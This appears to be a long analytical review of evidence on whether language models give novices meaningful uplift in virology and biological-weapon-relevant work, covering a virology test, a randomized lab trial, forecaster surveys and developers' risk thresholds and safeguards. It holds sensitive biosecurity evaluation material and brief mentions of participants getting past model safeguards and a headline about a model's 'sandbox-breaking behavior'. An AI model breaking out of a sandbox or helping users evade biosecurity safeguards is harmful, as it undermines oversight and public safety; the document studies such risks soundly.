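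The test's format may make models look more useful than they would be in practice. A student with dying cells does not have a list of up to ten statements, some of which describe the mistake, and it is easier to recognise a good explanation than to think of one. This doesn't make the comparison between o3 and the virologists unfair, because both had the same list. The scoring rule, however, may make models look less useful than they would be. Advice that is right on five points and wrong on the sixth gets no credit on the test, but it might well save the experiment, unless the sixth point is the one that matters.

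A more serious objection is that the test starts with a well-written question, which a novice may be unable to write. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner to the point of being stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how well beginners can do. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science worked on the VCT and other written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. On the VCT they scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, slightly above the 22.2% the study reports for experts. The 5.1% also supports SecureBio's claim that the questions are hard to look up, since the participants had plenty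 of time and a search engine.

But o3, one of the models the participants could use, had scored 43.8% on its own. The two figures come from different studies, and some participants may have relied on weaker models. Even so, adding a novice seems to have made the model's answers considerably worse. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on most of their tests, and suggest that people were not using the models as well as they could. Real beginners might do even worse, since some participants had evaluated language models before.

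The participants were also poor judges of their own answers. Across the tests, when people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. In a laboratory, a beginner who is certain of the wrong diagnosis has little reason to look for another one, and can lose weeks as a result. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't easily tell good advice from bad, though it shows that models help a little with this.

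None of these tests requires hands-on laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that even benchmarks designed to capture practical skills almost always miss many of the complexities of real work. It adds that existing evaluations arguably fail to measure the physical bottlenecks that make sceptics doubt the danger. A sceptic can therefore accept all of these scores and still think that a novice would fail in the laboratory.

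AI Frontiers draws a much more alarming conclusion from the test. It estimates that there are a few hundred virologists from top programmes, and argues that if language models give hundreds of millions of people the same skills, the probability of a deliberate release will rise by orders of magnitude. This holds only if a person with a model has the skills of a virologist. The VCT shows that people can now get expert advice on many virology problems on demand, which is worrying enough, but advice is only one of the things a virologist has. SecureBio said in 2025 that it and others would soon study whether AI assistance improves results in laboratories. The first large trial with novices found that AI helped less than forecasters had expected.

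## Forecasts of a laboratory trial of novices using language models

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict them. Most overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected the models to help a great deal, but in the main comparison the group with models did slightly worse.

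### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were in a biological field. They attended four hours a day, five days a week, and received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the models and 76 to work without them.

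The three core tasks were to grow human cells and keep them alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA into a larger molecule, and get cells to produce a harmless virus. Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills, so the main result was the share of participants who completed all three tasks. Participants also did a warm-up task with pipettes and a task on measuring RNA, neither of which counted towards the main result.

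Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try each task as often as time allowed. These conditions were harder than a university course, where someone shows students what to do, but easier than starting from nothing, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks.

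The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. One of these was o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the VCT that April. GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the trial ended. For the other group, Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

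The people who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began and fixed its statistical plan before learning who was in which group. It lowered the standard for virus production after the trial, while still blind, because it had given participants too little material to meet the original one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, partly funded the trial. Its members would benefit from a finding of little uplift, but the blinding left little room for a funder to influence the result.

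### Four successes against five

Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 with language models (5.2%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions count as failures in these figures.

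Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had a higher success rate than the other group, 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

The successes also came from a small number of people who did well at several tasks. In the internet group, 18% completed the DNA task and 12% produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% of the group, or one or two people, would have done both, but five did. Some participants were presumably more able or more persistent than the rest, and the main result depended heavily on how many of them happened to be in each group.

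Even with only nine successes, the results make a gain of 15 percentage points from using models very unlikely, because the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better. The 10-point gain that Righetti uses to define an "AI lab coach" is also very unlikely, even though these tasks were easier than synthesising a virus from start to finish.

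The trial can't rule out that models doubled a novice's chances, because doubling a 6.6% success rate adds less than 7 percentage points. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. Active Site would have needed roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13%.

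The trial was too small because Active Site, which based its plans on small pilots, had expected far more people to succeed. Its figures for each task can be compared with the results.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
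| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners expected models to help most with joining DNA, which involves a lot of computer work, and least with growing cells, which depends on careful handling and a trained eye. Models instead helped most with growing cells and least with joining DNA. More than half of the novices without models kept their cells alive, although biologists often cite cell culture as a skill people have to learn from a mentor.

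The advantage in growing cells is the best evidence that models helped, but it is not conclusive. The one-sided p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025, with success rates of 80% with models and 62.5% without. Hong and colleagues made no correction for testing several tasks, so one result like this could easily be due to chance. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, which makes a real effect more plausible.

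Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models help. The estimate for completing the three core tasks is 1.32, even though the group with language models did worse on that measure, because the calculation also uses the other results. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

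The researchers also tracked how far participants got. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage can produce a lead at many steps. Still, the result suggests that the models helped participants get started.

### What the forecasters expected

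Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, as the trial was ending. Parry and colleagues then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Who | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
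| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians for the biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The overall median forecast of 12% for the internet group was consistent with the result, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%. The median forecast of 27% for the group with models was much too high, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%. The superforecasters' forecast of 16% was also above that limit.

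Virologists made the largest errors, and their biggest was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% of these novices to succeed, more than four times the actual share. Although virologists had the skill themselves, they thought it was easier to pick up than the generalists did. The argument that outsiders underestimate tacit knowledge might suggest the opposite. The virologists may have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner, or they may have been thinking of their students, who get help when they are stuck.

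The virologists expected a smaller relative benefit from the models. Their medians imply that models raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling and the overall medians imply slightly more than a doubling. The virologists' ratio of 1.33 is very close to the pooled estimate of 1.32. That estimate is uncertain, and the ratio of two medians only roughly shows what individuals believed. Still, the comparison suggests that the superforecasters did better mainly because they knew how often beginners fail, rather than because they had a better idea of how much models help.

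### Did superforecasters really do better?

With only 17 virologists and 30 people in each of the other groups of respondents, the differences could be due to who happened to answer. Parry and colleagues found that none of the differences reached the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. The closest was on the group with models, where the median forecast was 40% among virologists and 20% among everyone else (p = 0.065). Comparing superforecasters with all the domain experts gave p = 0.239 for the group with models and p = 0.727 for the internet group.

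The last figure looks odd, since the medians behind it were 8.2% and 20%. The likely reason is that it comes from a t-test, which compares means. A few very high answers from superforecasters could have brought the two means close together even though the medians were far apart.

Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap to check how much their results depended on who was in the sample. They drew 30 answers at random from those of the 30 superforecasters, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They did the same for the other groups of forecasters, calculated the new medians, and repeated the process many times. In more than 75% of these resamples, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts for both groups in the trial, biosecurity experts had the next lowest, and virologists had the highest.

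The order therefore doesn't depend on one or two unusual answers. But the bootstrap resamples only the people who took part, so it tends to reproduce their order even if that order was partly luck. So the 75% isn't the probability that superforecasters in general would beat virologists on this question. Parry and colleagues call the order robust, which seems too strong, though they also warn against drawing definitive conclusions from one noisy result.

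Another reason for caution is that every group's median was too high, so the group with the lowest median was bound to be the most accurate. Superforecasters may have understood the laboratory work better, or they may just be sceptical of any large effect. Economists have found that forecasters on average overestimate treatment effects in social science studies, so a habit of guessing low would often make forecasts more accurate. That habit would not have helped on the virology test, where models did better than superforecasters and experts expected.

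### Why the models helped so little

People in the group with models averaged 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

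One explanation is that the novices lacked hands-on skill, which text can't supply, and another is that the models' advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers evidence that the advice was wrong. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task done entirely on a computer, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method.

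Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as asking for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which is 21% of the 56. But many had also asked for wrong pieces of DNA and then used those at the bench. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41%. Lack of practical skill therefore appears to explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

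The 41% is an upper estimate of how well the whole group would have done with correct advice, because people who got the computer work right despite the models' errors were probably more careful than the rest and may have been better at lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. The internet group did about equally badly on this task without advice from a model, so bad advice explains why models gave people no advantage, but not why the task was so hard.

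Still, the finding matters for anyone who treats the trial as proof that tacit knowledge will keep novices out. If wrong answers were the barrier, a better model could remove it much faster than a lack of hands-on skill would change. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They expect newer models to give novices more uplift. That expectation still rests on answer quality, which was a poor guide to laboratory results the first time.

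In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio draw on their years of laboratory work to argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so security policy shouldn't rely on people's inexperience. The trial partly supports this argument. Most novices could grow cells, but fewer than one in five completed each of the other two core tasks.

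Participants may also have been worse at using models than a determined person would be. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Righetti, who helped design both the trial and the earlier survey of experts, discusses this problem in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The results of such a trial depend on both the model's abilities and how well people use it, so they may understate how much the same model could help someone with months to learn. He still thinks the result shows that current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

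The trial also tested only whether AI helps complete beginners working alone, which is just one of the ways it could be dangerous. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, compares the trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with models were roughly four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without. The commentary's main worry is a novice who designs an experiment with AI and leaves the bench work to trained staff or machines, so that the novice's own lack of bench skills would hardly matter. The trial also did not test people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

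### What the result did to estimates of epidemic risk

Before seeing the trial's result, respondents gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median for these 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This small change can be reasonable, even for people who had just learned that they had overestimated the success rate with models by a factor of five. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 0.3% and attributes a third of it to novices who get help from AI. If the trial convinced her that such novices posed no danger, her estimate would fall only to 0.2%, because accidents and trained attackers would be as likely as before. She might also expect the models of 2028 to be much better than those in the trial. Respondents did cut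 their forecasts of whether novices could build a complete virus by more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

A shift from 0.3% to 0.2% is also small enough to depend on who is counted. Parry and colleagues note that one of their charts gives 0.2% for the full sample in the first survey, although their main text gives 0.3%. The individual changes are better evidence of a real effect, since almost three times as many people lowered their forecasts as raised them.

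The respondents' views moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts, but the survey can't show which of the two caused the change. Showing half the respondents only the result and the other half only the forecasts could have separated the two effects.

People who predicted the trial well might also be better at predicting epidemics. Parry and colleagues ranked participants by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top fifth consisted of 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts, with no virologists. This group's median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.18% in the first survey, compared with 0.3% for the full sample, and fell to 0.10% in the second.

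The most accurate forecasters thus thought an outbreak somewhat less likely, but they differed far more among themselves than from everyone else. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.01% or less, and another quarter put it at 0.725% or more, over 70 times as high. The group had only 15 people, so a couple of different answers near the middle could have moved its median from 0.18% to 0.3%. Two thirds of the group were also superforecasters, so the lower figure may just reflect how superforecasters answer this kind of question. Estimating the likelihood of an epidemic also requires knowing much more than how often beginners fail in a laboratory.

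### Forecasts of the next trial

The institute also asked what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 result, the median respondent predicted that 7% of the group with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

The middle half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only five successes would give a result in that range, and even if the true success rate were 7%, a repeat of the trial would produce exactly five less than one time in five. The narrow range shows how much the respondents agreed, not how close the next result will be to their forecasts. They had probably all started from the 5.2% they had just seen and added a little. They also answered well before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that wrong advice had held people back, so 7% may be too low for the models of 2026.

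Respondents then estimated the outbreak risk for 2028, assuming that a repeat of the trial in 2026 had produced particular results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the group with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did while the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The median therefore rose about fourfold when the success rate rose tenfold.

If a quarter of novices succeeded in 2026, it would mean that more people could do the work, and also that models had improved quickly and would probably be better still by 2028. The forecasts reflect both effects, so they don't show how much risk a given amount of uplift would cause by itself. But they show that a large effect in a repeat trial would alarm these respondents more than the small effect in the first trial had reassured them.

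No one appears to have published such a repeat by early November 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence on laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of this kind with human participants, but includes only two other laboratory experiments on biology. One is Anthropic's pilot with eight people. The other had ten people, and the half with AI did somewhat better, but that is too few to show much.

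Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running one about every six months, since the developers released four leading models during the first. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Righetti considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than the money.

A second trial of the same size could detect a large increase in success with models. If the success rate rose to 25%, about 19 of 77 people would finish, which would be hard to attribute to chance. But the trial couldn't reliably distinguish the forecast for 2026, equivalent to five successes, from the forecast for 2030, equivalent to eight or nine.

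## When models would give meaningful help with weapons: forecasts and developers' decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic apply stronger safeguards to models that might give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Forecasters have tried to predict when models would reach that point, but it is much harder to date than a particular score on a virology test. To check such a forecast, someone must first decide who the user is, what they are trying to do, what they could have done without the model, and how much difference the model must make.

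The measured benefit of a single model can depend on who uses it. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on questions about creating a biological threat. With access to the model, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale, and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher. These effects were not statistically significant, but if the pattern is real, a model could give experts meaningful help well before it gives students any.

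The choice of comparison matters because AI improves in small steps. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at a task without AI, and each new model adds two percentage points. After five releases, 12% succeed, six times as many as at the start. Someone who compares each model with the one before it will see a gain of only two points each time, and may never conclude that a threshold has been crossed.

Meaningful help is hard to define even when a company sets a numerical threshold. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of attack planning, people with only the internet scored 25%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63%. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant risk at five times the internet group's score. Epoch AI pointed out that this would be 125%, so either the scale went above 100% or no plan could have reached the threshold. Epoch AI also found the basis for the threshold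 unclear.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for help with known weapons and a "Critical" threshold mainly for new ones. Anthropic now calls its corresponding thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the wording of CB-1. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.)

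| | OpenAI's High | Anthropic's CB-1 |
|---|---|---|
| User | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Task | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Comparison | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Not stated in the definition |
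| Size of effect | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly help" |

Anthropic's threshold covers a longer task than OpenAI's because it includes deploying the weapon. A model that could help a chemistry graduate make a known agent, but not deploy it, might therefore cross only OpenAI's threshold.

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 avoids the problem of small steps because it counts every gain since before ChatGPT existed. Researchers cannot run experiments with the internet of 2021, so they have to approximate it by blocking chatbots on today's internet, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. Anthropic seems to have a similar comparison in mind, since the stronger safeguards it announced in May 2025 targeted help that adds to what is possible without language models.

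Neither company gives a number for the size of the effect. Because they use the words "meaningful" and "significantly", two people could look at the same trial results and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. Righetti's "AI lab coach" threshold would let them agree, because it is set at an additional 10% of science graduates succeeding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, also criticizes the High threshold for biology because it isn't clear what capability it refers to.

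OpenAI also defines severe harm differently from the surveys, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. A model could therefore count as High because it makes smaller attacks more likely, without greatly changing the risk that the institute's respondents estimated.

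A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it could be connected to equipment and complete the whole process of creating a known or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for new weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it replaced a description based on helping expert-backed teams with a more specific requirement that a model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports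 that Anthropic calls this a clarification. But Anthropic (2026) writes in its public list of policy changes that the update "revises" the threshold to follow the danger more closely.

The new wording looks harder to meet. A model that halved an expert team's work could plausibly have met the old description, but it would not meet the new one if the team still needed its leading specialist. Forecasts made before May 2026 therefore concern a somewhat different event from the one Anthropic now assesses.

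### One author's dates for four thresholds

In a forum post from the second half of 2025, one author estimated when models would cross four thresholds, which separate help for experts from help for novices and "basic" support from "advanced" support. Basic support is help acquiring and deploying a weapon that needs no advanced research, while advanced support is help with the research needed to develop a new one. The table gives the author's median dates.

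| Who gets the help | Basic support: known weapons | Advanced support: new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Already reached, months earlier | Late 2026 |
| Novices | Late 2025 | Early 2028 |

The author thought models had already reached the threshold for basic help to experts because they outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test and researchers were widely using chatbots. OpenAI had also reported that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Of this evidence, only OpenAI's report is about weapons, and it concerns planning.

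For novices, the author relied on Anthropic's planning trial and the companies' expectations. In April 2025, OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices. The author acknowledged that evidence on attack planning was extremely unclear and that nobody had tested novices on making a virus. The median of late 2025 therefore depends heavily on the developers' own expectations and is not independent support for them.

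The date for advanced help to experts is extrapolated from METR's estimates of the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete half the time. For GPT-5 that length was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it had been doubling about every four months. Two more doublings would take it past eight hours by about April 2026. Tasks that models complete 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long, so reaching eight hours at that level would take two further doublings, until about December 2026. The author assumed that a model able to do a day's expert work fairly reliably could also speed up weapons research.

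That assumption is the weak point, because a programmer often finds out within minutes that code doesn't work, while a biologist can wait weeks to learn that an experiment has failed. The author accepts this and calls evaluations in other fields very weak proxies at best.

To forecast when models could give novices advanced help, the author imagined a virologist guiding a few people with biology degrees through original research using only phone calls, emails and video meetings. A model that could do this would be close to matching human intelligence in general, which the author expected around 2028. The biology forecast is therefore mostly a forecast about general AI, for which the author said naming a month would hardly be meaningful.

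Other forecasts from 2025 gave similar dates for meaningful help to novices. In June, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold soon (Fortune, 2025). *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters, describes a model in late 2025 that can offer terrorists substantial help with designing biological weapons. The forum author noted how closely this matched the late-2025 median. But all of these people were looking at the same test scores and company statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked from different information.

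The forum forecast's late-2025 median for novices and known weapons is close to the judgement of Anthropic, which concluded in 2026 that a model had probably crossed that threshold. Someone who wants to see novices succeed in a laboratory can't score the forecast yet, because the only large trial tested models from the middle of 2025. For new weapons, Anthropic still judged in November 2026 that its latest model had not reached the threshold. If that holds until the end of the year, the forecast's late-2026 median will have been too early by Anthropic's standard. One such miss would be weak evidence about the author's judgement, since events should arrive after their median dates about half the time.

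### What the developers decided

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. The company describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that reaches a certain capability must have stricter safeguards. Anthropic made its first big decision under the policy before it knew whether the model had reached that capability.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 protections and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with the less strict Level 2 protections. The Level 3 measures included more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model. They also included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and replies in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these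 measures because it expected later models to need them, even though Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not.

Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Under its policy, a model must have stronger safeguards if it reaches the threshold or if the company can't show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

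OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software to carry out long tasks. It treated the system as High in biology as a precaution. When it released GPT-5 in August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Novices in Active Site's trial used models of this generation that summer and did no better on the main measure than novices with only the internet.

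According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic went further in 2026 and judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because the model could combine knowledge from different fields and gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic still called the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible". The threshold describes what a model can do, while the risk also depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work and whether anyone wants to use it for an attack.

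Anthropic tested how much Mythos Preview and other models could help people with doctorates in biology write plans for a hypothetical catastrophe. The 33 participants scored an average of 0.64 with models and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. The test showed an effect on plans written by experts, while CB-1 is about people with a basic technical background making and using a weapon, so Anthropic had to use judgement to decide what the result implied for CB-1.

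Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the revised threshold for new weapons. In November the company released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a description of the exercises behind this decision. Teams of experts worked with the model on harmless stand-ins for weapons research, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

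The estimates of time saved are opinions about what people would have done without the model, and the participants had just spent many hours relying on it. An actual comparison group might have done better than they expected. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have led to a different one. Forecasters need that number too, because without it they are largely predicting when Anthropic's staff will decide that a model has crossed CB-2.

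### Why a precaution doesn't settle a forecast

A company can have good reason to apply safeguards to a model that it thinks is probably harmless. Let p be the probability that the model gives meaningful help, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth having when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the loss from a model that gives meaningful help would be 50 times the cost of safeguards, the company should add them whenever the probability of such help is above 2%. It could be 95% sure that the model gives no meaningful help and still be right to add safeguards. The company's decision therefore doesn't show that a forecaster whose median date for such help was late 2025 was right.

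In the second half of 2025, forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a model with a High score or above by the end of the year, and a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce that one of its systems was at Level 3. Both companies had already introduced the corresponding safeguards. The forecasters may have doubted that safeguards introduced as a precaution would count, or they may not have been paying attention. Few people answered, so the percentages mean little, but questions about what companies announce need to specify whether precautions count.

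Developers also change safeguards for reasons unrelated to how much a model helps. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in 2026, but this is not evidence that its models had become less able to help with weapons. In August it changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, so that legitimate work would not be blocked, and kept its restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. It also offers the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.2, to life science organisations it has verified.

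The absence of a Critical declaration is weak evidence as well. OpenAI has committed to halting development of a model that reaches Critical, so declaring one would be a far greater burden than adding filters to a High model. The definitions may also change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

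In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This is relevant to the argument about motive, and it suggests that thresholds written around novices may miss some of the people worth worrying about. But nobody knows what the scientists would have managed without Claude, so the case doesn't show how much it helped them.

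### Novices working at a computer

The study of computer-based tasks by Zhang and colleagues, which included the Virology Capabilities Test, found the clearest measured effect on novices so far. It used eight sets of biology tasks and allowed participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten non-scientists did the written tests, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills did longer tasks that involved coding. Each of the 47 worked either with or without models.

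People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report that the group with models was 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio rather than a ratio of success rates. A person who is right 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, between three and four times the original. This fits the study's adjusted estimate of a rise from about 5% to over 17%.

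The gains varied a lot from task to task. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31% for experts who had only the internet. On a coding task from another set, the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. Experts still scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, at 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

The design has some weaknesses. The ten people in the written part alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, so the tasks each person did with a model were not randomly assigned. Everyone also knew when they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Although each person answered many questions, ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

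Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But some of these participants may not have asked for anything a model would refuse. Opus 4, which had Level 3 protections, became available only halfway through the study, and just 11% of participants used it. The finding therefore applies mostly to the safeguards that came before the decisions of 2025.

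The laboratory trial found no comparable gain, but both results can be right. A user can get full credit on a written test by copying a model's answer, while in a laboratory they still have to carry out the advice. The internet alone was also less useful on the written tests than in the laboratory. SecureBio had made the Virology Capabilities Test questions hard to look up, whereas novices growing cells could watch videos of others doing it.

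People in the laboratory could learn from their mistakes, too. A novice whose cells died could try again the next week, with or without a model, while someone who gave a wrong answer on a written test often got no sign that it was wrong. The participants also differed, since half of those in the laboratory trial were in a biological field.

A written test can also detect much smaller effects because it collects many answers from each person, whereas only nine people in the laboratory trial completed all three core tasks.

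However, models also gave bad advice on the computer-based part of the laboratory trial's DNA task, so physical skill isn't the whole explanation. A large gain on one set of computer tasks doesn't guarantee a gain on another. Zhang and colleagues say it is an urgent and open question how their results carry over to a laboratory.

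## How the 2025 survey linked milestones to epidemic risk

In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely an epidemic would be if AI reached certain milestones. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that a model had matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in early 2026.

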